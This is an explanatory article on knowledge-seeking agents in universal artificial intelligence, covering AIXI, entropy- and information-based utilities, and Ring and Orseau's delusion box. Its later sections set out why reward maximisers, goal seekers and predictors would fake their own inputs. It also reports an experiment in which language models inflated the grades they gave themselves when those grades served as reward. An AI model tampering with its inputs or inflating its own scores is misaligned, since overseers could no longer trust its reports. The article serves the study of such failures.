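# Knowledge-seeking agents in universal artificial intelligence and their resistance to self-delusion

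## What is a universal agent, and what can it be made to want?

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech, introduced it in 2011 as part of universal artificial intelligence, the theory of how an agent should behave if it had unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge of its surroundings. The agent is relevant to AI safety because Ring and Orseau argued the same year, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, that it would not keep using a device that lets it fake its own inputs, whereas agents that maximise reward, reach goals or predict well would.

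Knowledge-seeking agents have nearly the same design as AIXI, an older reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. In this theory, a "belief" is formally a weight attached to a hypothesis, and what an agent "wants" is the number its planning rule maximises.

### The loop, the history and the mixture

The agent and the environment take turns. At each step, the agent outputs an action, and the environment performs a computation the agent cannot see and returns an observation, which may include a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and observations so far is called the history, and it is the only evidence the agent has about the environment.

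Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) simplifies this problem by making assumptions. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that many standard algorithms assume the agent observes the full state of its environment and can always get back to where it was. The universal theory drops both assumptions, so two situations that look the same may differ, and some mistakes are permanent.

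The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it carries a whole set of candidates, the model class $\mathcal{M}$. Each environment $\nu$ in the class is a complete hypothesis: give it a history $h$ and an action $a$, and it returns a probability for every possible next observation $o$. Each also has a weight $w_\nu$, the agent's current belief that $\nu$ is the true one. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average, called the mixture and written ξ:

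$$\xi(o \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(o \mid ha)$$

When the observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by $\nu(o \mid ha)/\xi(o \mid ha)$, so an environment gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

An agent might have two hypotheses about a button. Under the first, pressing it always lights a lamp; under the second, a fair coin flip determines whether each press lights the lamp. If the agent gives the hypotheses equal initial weight, their mixture assigns probability 3/4 to the lamp lighting on the first press. If it lights, the first hypothesis's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second success raises it to 4/5. If the lamp ever fails to light, that weight drops to zero, and no later observation can raise it.

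An environment with zero weight can never gain weight, so the theory gives every environment in the class a positive weight at the start. It also assumes that the true environment is in the class, which Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, calls the only strong assumption in the set-up.

### AIXI

AIXI makes that assumption about as mild as it can be by putting every environment that a computer program could simulate into the model class. If physics is computable, as most researchers in the field suppose, the real world is in there too. The starting weights come from a simplicity prior that Ray Solomonoff had proposed for prediction in the 1960s:

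$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\nu$. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits starts with less than a millionth. So the agent keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, but it needs a lot of evidence before it gives a complicated one much weight.

Choosing an action is then a matter of looking ahead. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps and now stands at step $t$, with the reward $r$ counted as part of each observation, it reads:

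$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \,[\,r_t + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce exactly this series of observations in response to this series of actions. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict the history from the sum. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can behave like a noisy environment. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come.

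The rest of the calculation alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over observations. It starts at the final step. For each possible history up to that step, it averages the reward over the observations that could follow each action and selects the action with the highest average. That average becomes the value of that history. The calculation then moves back one step and does the same with the values just computed, continuing until it reaches the present. Hutter likens the procedure to minimax search in games such as chess, where a program assumes its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. AIXI instead averages over the environment's possible replies.

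Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K(\nu)$ in general and the search covers every possible future. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although no one watching could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version is limit-computable if it only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward.

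Theorists use AIXI even though it is incomputable, mainly as an upper bound on performance. It earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior, so no real system can beat it on that measure. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare its role to that of thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into a recipe for a modern engine. Ring and Orseau use incomputable agents because only they can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If such an agent does something its designers did not intend, bad planning is not the explanation, so the goal is the likely cause.

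AIXI is incomputable, but its model class contains only computable environments, so AIXI cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses. It models the world as something it acts on from outside. This idealisation does not fit a robot that can reach its own circuits.

### From reward to utility

In AIXI's formula the reward is a number that arrives from outside, inside the observation. Nothing in the planning depends on that. A utility agent keeps the model class, the mixture and the alternating search, and replaces the reward with a function $u(h)$ of the history, which the designer fixes in advance. An ordinary reward maximiser is then the special case in which $u$ reads off the latest reward. Ring and Orseau's planner comes down to two lines:

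$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid ha)\, v(hao), \qquad v(h) = \gamma(t,k)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The first line defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that may follow it. The second defines the value of a history as its own utility plus the value of the best next action. The factor $\gamma(t,k)$ is the weight that an agent planning at step $t$ gives to utility at step $k$.

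The same planner can produce four different agents, depending on its utility function. A reward learner's utility is its latest reward. A goal seeker gets 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 at all other times. A prediction seeker gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and a knowledge seeker's utility measures what it has learned about its environment. All four functions take only the history as input, which leaves them open to manipulation by a device that falsifies observations.

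For years this generalisation remained mostly a sketch. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credit Orseau's universal agents with hinting at a wide class of utility functions, then develop the missing mathematics. They are motivated partly by alignment. AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, so agents whose goals a user can specify are worth studying.

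Replacing rewards with a general utility function exposes a problem. Some programs in the model class stop producing output after a while, so they predict only the beginning of a history. For a reward maximiser, the missing part adds nothing to the total reward, but a general utility function has to assign a value to the incomplete history. One tradition interprets the break as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation, and they develop an alternative in which the missing probability represents ignorance.

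The factor $\gamma(t,k)$ is the agent's horizon. The agent needs some form of horizon because a sum over an endless future can be infinite for every plan, leaving no best plan. The usual choice is geometric, with each step counting for a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the next 29 steps carry 95 per cent of the total weight, and the agent mostly ignores what comes after. With 0.99, it takes 299 steps to reach the same share. Ring and Orseau give their agents different horizons to suit their goals. The reward learner counts every step equally up to a fixed distance. For the goal seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success, so it favours succeeding early. The knowledge seeker gives weight to a single step some way off, because it cares about how much it will know by then, regardless of when it learned it.

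### Why AIXI stops exploring

An agent that does not know its environment has to divide its time between exploiting the best course it has found and exploring in case there is a better one. AIXI has no separate rule for this. Genewein and colleagues describe the trade-off as solved implicitly, because an exploratory action that seems likely to bring reward later already has a high expected reward. AIXI therefore takes such actions and stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment, which can happen too early.

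*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that can be checked by hand, in which an agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until an unknown time step, when it switches to 1 permanently. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening, 1/4 to it having already happened, and 1/4 to it happening later, spread over all future steps. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 has a value of 0.5.

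At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, where 0.45 is the value of losing one reward and then taking the safe action forever. This is more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent should explore. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, it then assigns probability 102/103 to the date never coming. Another try is now worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the date was step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on, and will never learn this.

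The agent in this story calculates correctly, and more computing power would not help it. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI itself can fail in this way, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. In Aslanides's version, where values run from 0 to 1, there is always some computable environment in which, from some time on, the agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value at every step. AIXI learns to predict correctly what its own course of action will bring, but it may never learn what other courses would have brought.

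This does not contradict AIXI's optimality, which concerns the average over all environments, so the agent can still do badly in the particular environment it faces. The prior matters more here than in pure prediction, where enough data will correct a bad one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, such a prior can keep a Bayesian agent from taking any exploratory action, so it never collects the evidence that would prove its belief wrong.

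It is debatable whether stopping exploration is a defect. Cohen and colleagues think it looks reasonable because they prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that explores enough to guarantee eventually optimal behaviour in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. But AIXI is the wrong model for anyone who mainly wants an agent to learn, and this was one motive for designing agents that only explore. Another, from Aslanides, is that the choice of reward signal is arbitrary, whereas the amount an agent has learned is an objective quantity once its model class and prior are fixed.

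### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

To pay an agent for learning, one needs a unit for it. Information theory supplies two measures, both in bits. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ says how uncertain it leaves one about the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

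The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads a probability of 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.74 bits, which is the average weight of evidence each toss provides against the forecast. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the forecast is 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

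The same measure applies to an agent's beliefs, with $p$ as the weights after an observation and $q$ as the weights before it. The agent with the button and the lamp began with two equally likely hypotheses. If its first press lights the lamp, its beliefs shift by 0.08 bits. If the lamp stays dark, the agent can rule out one hypothesis, and its beliefs shift by a full bit.

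## How can a desire for knowledge be written as a formula?

Ring and Orseau began by counting what the agent has ruled out. Their environments are deterministic programs, and a program that contradicts the history drops out for good. Let $\rho(q)$ be the weight that the agent gave to program $q$ before it had seen anything. The utility of a history is minus the total weight of the programs that survive it:

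$$u(h) = -\rho(h), \qquad \rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q)$$

These are the original weights, not the current beliefs, which always add up to one because Bayes' rule rescales them after every observation. The total original weight of the surviving programs can only shrink, and the decrease measures how much the agent has ruled out. If the total starts at 1, utility starts at −1 and rises towards zero. It never reaches zero because the true program always survives, along with any others that no experiment could distinguish from it.

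### Square and Shannon

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, gave this agent a theory of its own. Later work usually presents it through two utilities that score one observation at a time. Both depend only on the probability that the mixture gave to the observation:

$$u_{\text{Square}}(o) = -\xi(o \mid ha), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(o) = -\log_2 \xi(o \mid ha)$$

Either way, the agent scores highest when it sees something it thought improbable. This amounts to learning if every environment in the model class is deterministic. Each environment then gives the next observation a probability of 1 or 0, so $\xi(o \mid ha)$ is the share of the agent's belief that lies with the environments that predicted $o$. When $o$ arrives, it refutes all the others, and the surviving weight falls by exactly that factor:

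$$\rho(hao) = \rho(h)\,\xi(o \mid ha)$$

An observation with a probability of 1/10 eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining weight. Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication of probabilities into addition, so an agent's Shannon utilities over its life sum to $-\log_2 \rho(h)$, which is the 2011 utility on a different scale.

The two utilities are named after the form of their expected values before the agent acts. Expected Square utility is $-\sum_o \xi(o)^2$, a negated sum of squares, and expected Shannon utility is $-\sum_o \xi(o)\log_2 \xi(o)$, the entropy of the agent's prediction. Both are highest when the prediction spreads evenly over many outcomes, so the literature calls the two agents entropy-seeking.

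Shannon and square utility treat rare events differently. An observation with a probability of one in a thousand has a Shannon utility of about 10 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20. Square utility cannot exceed zero, and both observations are within a thousandth of that limit. Aslanides notes that Shannon utility has no upper bound, so an agent that maximises it will always prefer the rarer event.

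### Eight worlds and a television

For example, a world might contain a hidden string of three bits. There are then eight possible worlds, and the agent gives each a weight of 1/8. One of the agent's actions, "look", reveals the next bit of the string.

Before the first look, half the worlds predict a 0 and half predict a 1, so each bit has a probability of 1/2. The look yields 1 bit of Shannon utility and leaves four worlds possible. The second look leaves two, and the third leaves one. By then the agent has gained 3 bits in total, and its 2011 utility has risen from −1 to −1/8. Further looks only repeat what it knows. The mixture gives the repeated bit a probability of 1, so the Shannon utility is 0 and the Square utility is −1, the lowest possible. So far, both formulas behave as a measure of knowledge should.

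If the room also has a television, watching it for one step produces one of 16 symbols at random, each equally likely whatever the hidden string is. The mixture gives each symbol a probability of 1/16, so a step of television earns 4 bits of Shannon utility, compared with 1 bit for a look at the string. Square utility is also higher for the television, at −1/16 compared with −1/2. These figures stay the same however long the agent watches. An agent with either utility will therefore watch the television from the first step and never look at the string, so after a million symbols it will still consider all eight worlds equally likely.

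The earlier argument fails here because an improbable observation no longer implies that an environment has been refuted. Each symbol had probability 1/16 in every world, so seeing one divides the weights of all eight worlds by 16 and leaves their relative weights unchanged. A television with only two symbols would score the same as a look, and any evenly random source with more than two would score higher. Aslanides points out that an adversary can always build such a trap by giving the source enough symbols to outscore everything else in the world. The Square and Shannon agents that Aslanides ran in a simulated gridworld did get stuck this way.

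In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, Orseau said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television for ever, adding that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". This is a serious concession, because the agent's main attraction was its resistance to self-delusion. The television does not falsify the agent's inputs, but it affects the agent's behaviour in the same way that a machine for faking rewards affects a reward maximiser's.

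Programs that may stop without producing any output cause similar trouble. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action returns 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so its output would reveal which environment is the true one, but it produces output only one time in ten. The second action returns 0 half of the time in both environments. Summed over the observations that can occur, the informative action scores 0.43 bits and the useless one 0.5, so the Shannon agent takes the useless one. This fault also arises with the simplicity prior over all programs, for which theorists designed these agents, because that prior has gaps of the same kind.

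### Paying only for information

The mixture $\xi(o)$ is the sum of each environment's weight $w_\nu$ times its prediction $\nu(o)$. (The formulas from here on leave out the history and action.) An agent may be unable to predict $o$ because it does not know which environment it is in, and the weights $w_\nu$ represent this uncertainty. Or the environments themselves may be random, in which case the uncertainty is in the probabilities $\nu(o)$ and learning cannot remove it. Square and Shannon utility depend only on $\xi(o)$, so the entropy-seeking agents do not distinguish between the two cases.

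Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with an agent they called KL-KSA, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the information-seeking agent, and its utility is the information gain, meaning the fall in the entropy of its beliefs:

$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid o))$$

Here $w$ is the set of weights before the observation and $w(\cdot \mid o)$ is the set after it. The formula depends only on beliefs about environments, so the agent gains nothing from an observation that doesn't change those beliefs.

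When the agent plans, it does not yet know what it will observe, so it needs the average of this quantity. The average turns out to have a simple form, and four steps lead to it. Start by writing out both entropies and weighting each observation by its probability under the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_o \xi(o) \left[ \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid o) \log_2 w(\nu \mid o) - \sum_\nu w(\nu) \log_2 w(\nu) \right]$$

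Bayes' rule states that $\xi(o)\, w(\nu \mid o) = w(\nu)\, \nu(o)$. Substituting this into the left-hand part of the bracket gives

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_o \nu(o) \log_2 w(\nu \mid o)$$

The right-hand part does not depend on $o$. Since the probabilities $\nu(o)$ sum to one for each environment, multiplying by them changes nothing, and the two parts can share one sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_o \nu(o) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid o)}{w(\nu)}$$

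By Bayes' rule again, the ratio of new weight to old is $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$. The inner sum is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\nu$ from the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

The expected information gain of an action is the average difference between each hypothesized environment's prediction and the agent's overall prediction, weighted by the agent's belief in that environment. An action is worth taking if the hypotheses predict different results, which is close to how a scientist chooses an experiment.

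For a look, each world assigns its own bit a probability of 1, while the mixture assigns it 1/2. The divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit in all eight worlds, so the average is 1 bit. For the television, each world assigns every symbol a probability of 1/16, and so does the mixture, so the divergence is zero in every world. The information-seeking agent takes its three looks and never has a reason to watch the television.

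The same algebra shows exactly what went wrong with Shannon utility. The entropy of the mixture splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu) + \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

The left-hand sum is noise, the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in. The right-hand sum is expected information gain. A Shannon agent maximises the total, while an information-seeking agent maximises only the information gain. The table applies this to the example and to the button from earlier, which either always lights a lamp or does so on a fair coin flip.

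| Action | Square utility | Shannon utility | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a new bit | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Look at a known bit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button once | −0.625 | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Watch the television | −0.0625 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |

If every environment in the class is deterministic, the noise column is always zero, so the Shannon agent and the information-seeking agent agree on the value of every plan, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also states. Orseau told MIRI, however, that the new agent seemed likely to behave better even in deterministic environments, because it would leave one source of information for a while to explore others. These statements are compatible because the agent's model class can include noisy hypotheses, as the 2013 class does, even when the world is deterministic, and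 then the two agents can disagree.

A single observation can make information gain negative. Suppose the agent begins 90 per cent sure that the lamp depends on a coin flip, and the lamp lights. Its belief in the coin drops to 82 per cent, so it is less certain than before, and the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.22 bits. Its utility for that step is therefore negative, even though it has learned something. One could instead measure the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and here is 0.04 bits. The choice makes no difference to planning one step ahead, since both measures average 0.09 bits over the two possible outcomes.

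### Earlier work on curious machines

Statisticians had used information gain and similar quantities to design experiments long before 2013. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) brought information gain into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. Their agent kept a running estimate of how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. Its reward was how much the latest experience had changed that estimate, and it learned from this reward using a standard algorithm. They tried three measures of this change, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

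The larger test had 100 states, and in 99 of them every action had a fixed result. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state, so nearly everything worth learning was there. The curious agent discovered this and kept going back. It needed 26 million steps to collect almost all the information in the environment, compared with 1.6 billion for an agent that acted at random. Its advantage took time to appear, and in a smaller version of the test it was far behind random exploration after the first thousand steps.

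This agent was drawn to the random state because it did not know the probabilities there, which were real facts about its environment. The reward for each visit shrank roughly in proportion to the number of earlier visits, so the attraction faded. The television in the three-bit example offers nothing to learn, because the 16 symbols are equally likely in every world the agent considers. If an information-seeking agent did not know how often each symbol came up, it would watch for a while to find out, and then its interest would decline.

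Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, came closer still to the 2013 agent. They proved that the expected information gain of an action equals the mutual information between the unknown environment and the next observation, which is the belief-weighted divergence derived above. They then showed how to plan for it over many steps. The value of an action is its own expected gain plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, and calculating these values backwards from the end of the agent's life gives the best policy. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

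They also warned against treating information as an ordinary reward. Rewards always add up, but information gains, measured as the divergence of new beliefs from old, add up only on average. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence between the current and original beliefs rose and fell because some observations moved the agent back towards its original beliefs.

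Small gains in information can also add up without limit, leaving an agent with an infinite future no finite total by which to compare its plans. If a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the first flip is expected to yield about 0.28 bits of information and the hundredth about 0.007. The total still grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of flips. Discounting later gains usually solves this, though Sun and colleagues constructed a case where it fails. Another remedy, from Lattimore, is a prior with finite entropy, which limits the total because an agent cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it started with.

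*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) defines a more general agent, which works with any prior and any countable model class, including the class of all computable stochastic environments. The paper also proves theorems about what the agent will eventually learn. Later writers treat this work and that of Storck and colleagues as one line of research. For example, *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits knowledge-seeking agents to both.

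### No teacher and no dilemma

Orseau wanted more from these agents than better exploration. A reward maximiser such as AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it depends on somebody, whom Orseau calls a "teacher", to supply its rewards. The journal version of the paper, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, suggests that this makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. A knowledge seeker computes its utility from its own history and beliefs, so it can start work in any environment without instructions. Orseau places it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, because it chooses actions as AIXI does, but does so to work out where its observations come from.

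This is true of the agent once it is running, but somebody must first choose its model class, prior and horizon, and these choices shape what it does as a reward would, though less directly. A drawback of having no reward signal is that nobody can tell the agent that one question matters more than another, so it values a bit about the hidden string exactly as much as a bit about the laws of physics. Lattimore's BayesExp agent therefore uses information-seeking as a component. It pursues reward as AIXI does, but switches to the information-seeking policy for a stretch whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time.

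Orseau also claims that a knowledge seeker does not have to choose between exploring and exploiting. In the interview, Orseau said that "exploration is exploitation". In the case of the safe and risky actions, AIXI tried the risky one at step 100 and then never again. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, so the agent can learn nothing from it. The risky action might have started to give rewards at any step, so trying it again always provides some information, however little, and an information-seeking agent keeps trying it.

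The claim holds for the conflict between knowledge and reward, but the agent still has to weigh knowledge now against knowledge later. Suppose it has three steps left. It can take its three looks and gain 3 bits, or spend two steps walking down an empty corridor to a sign with 256 equally likely readings and gain 8 bits. If it maximised the gain at each step, it would take the looks. It has to plan ahead to choose the corridor, and Sun and colleagues describe this balance between an action's immediate gain and the later gains it makes possible.

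### Whose knowledge?

The amount an agent has learned is objective only once its model class and prior are fixed, and it depends heavily on both.

How much information an agent expects to gain depends on its prior. Suppose an agent enters the three-bit world 99 per cent convinced that the string is 000, and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the other seven strings. The entropy of its beliefs is 0.11 bits, so it expects to gain only that much from observing all three bits, while the open-minded agent expected to gain 3 bits. It would rather look at a single hidden fair coin, which offers 1 bit. If the string turns out to be 111, to which it had given a one-in-700 chance, its information gain is still only 0.11 bits, because the formula compares how certain the agent was before and after, and the agent was already nearly certain of the wrong string. If information gain is instead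 measured as the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, the gain from the same discovery is 9.5 bits.

Some arbitrariness remains even with a simplicity prior, which favours no particular subject matter. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, or formally the universal machine, and theorists have no agreed way to choose one. Two agents with different machines can therefore rank the same experiments differently.

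The model class matters even more, because it determines what there is to know. Sun and colleagues describe an agent whose predictions depend on an unknown number only through its sign. That agent can learn only whether the number is positive or negative. At the other extreme, a class can contain questions that no observation will settle. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. An agent with a very broad class always has such hypotheses left over, so the entropy of its beliefs may never reach zero.

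Whether an agent learns anything from the television can depend on the choice of class. Suppose the television shows ten symbols and then goes dark. In one agent's class, the symbols are random. Another agent's class contains no randomness and instead has a separate environment for each of the $16^{10}$ possible recordings, all equally likely. The two agents make identical predictions at every step, since both give each symbol a probability of 1/16. The first agent gains nothing by watching, while the second gains 4 bits per symbol, 40 in all, because each symbol rules out fifteen-sixteenths of the recordings it still considered possible.

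A Shannon agent would value the broadcast equally under either description, because its utility depends only on the mixture. Information gain depends on how the designer divides the mixture into environments, so the 2013 repair works only if the agent's class includes the hypothesis that a source is random, with enough prior weight. The class of all computable stochastic environments includes this hypothesis, and the simplicity prior gives it far more weight than any one long recording because "sixteen equally likely symbols" is a short description. A designer who builds a smaller class has to add the hypothesis explicitly.

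## Why would a reward maximiser fake its inputs and a knowledge seeker not?

A knowledge seeker, like a reward maximiser, computes its utility from its observations. If it could write those observations itself, one might expect it to invent discoveries and stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagined a device that would allow this, the delusion box, and worked out what each of their four agents would do with it.

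### How the box works

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which is called the inner environment. At each step $t$ the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$. This passes through a function $d_t$, and the agent receives only the result:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent's action has two parts. The first, $a^e_t$, acts on the inner environment, for example by pulling a lever. The second, $d_t$, is the program the box runs at that step, and the agent can choose any program that turns one observation into another. At first the box runs the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment cannot read $d_t$, so it cannot respond to the choice of program.

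The box represents shortcuts that a capable agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. In a mild version familiar from robotics, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn that driving in circles brings as much reward as exploring.

The agent has to discover by trial that the box exists and that part of each action controls its own inputs. Ring and Orseau's arguments assume that it has explored enough to give the box a high enough probability, $P(DB)$, for each argument to hold. AIXI may stop exploring before then, so the results describe an agent that has found the box and do not guarantee that every agent will find it.

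### The reward maximiser

Statement 1 is that the reward maximiser will use the box. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box off. If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1 at every step. If it does not exist, the attempt gives at worst nothing, so using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step. Leaving it off gives $\bar r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not. The agent therefore uses the box once

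$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, and 0.91 if it earns 0.9. The threshold stays below 1 as long as honest behaviour earns less than the maximum reward, so an agent that is nearly certain of the box will use it.

These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that a world without a box gives the full reward for honest behaviour and nothing for a failed attempt at faking. If honest behaviour earned 0.5 in both kinds of world, a probability just above 1/2 would be enough.

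A reward maximiser can fake its reward without blinding itself, because the reward is only one component of its observation. It can overwrite that number and let everything else through. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information. The agent also has no internal check that would stop it. They note that even a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would use the delusion box. A change counts as useful if it serves the machine's existing goal, and the box serves that goal very well. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise rewards.

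The word "wireheading" comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that the delusion box matches these experiments exactly only for a reward maximiser. The other agents have no reward signal to stimulate, so applying the idea to them is an extrapolation, though Hibbard finds it a natural one.

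A recent theorem covers the case where there is no uncertainty about whether the box exists. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent with a faking action that always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest work produces at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, faking forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. One step of honest work, followed by the best possible behaviour, is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Faking is therefore worth at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more, whatever the discount factor.

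They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, the reward for one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside scorer set the reward, both were about 0.20. The incentive caused only part of the inflation. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so models that faked their grades did not always stop doing the task.

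The models did not need to plan in this experiment. Training strengthened whatever had earned a high reward, including high grades. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the incentive exists and has an effect, which is weaker than Statement 1's prediction about an agent that finds the box by reasoning.

### The goal seeker and the predictor

Statement 2 is that the goal seeker will also use the box. A designer can define the goal only in terms of observations, because the agent has no other information about its environment. For example, a robot meant to climb a hill might count as successful when its camera and altimeter show certain readings for three steps in a row, but the box can produce those readings immediately.

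Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of steps the agent needs to achieve it honestly. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, faking is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$ and honest success at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,|o^+| - l}$$

If the faked series takes 3 steps and the climb takes 10, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1/128. An agent that thinks the box very unlikely will still try it, because the agent is impatient and the climb takes much longer. If faking takes as long as climbing, the threshold is 1 and the agent no longer has a reason to cheat on this argument.

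Statement 3 is that the prediction seeker will also use the box, and the argument depends on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Suppose only two observations are possible and every environment is deterministic. The agent predicts the observation backed by at least half of the remaining weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. In an environment with a starting weight of $\rho(q)$, the agent therefore makes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes.

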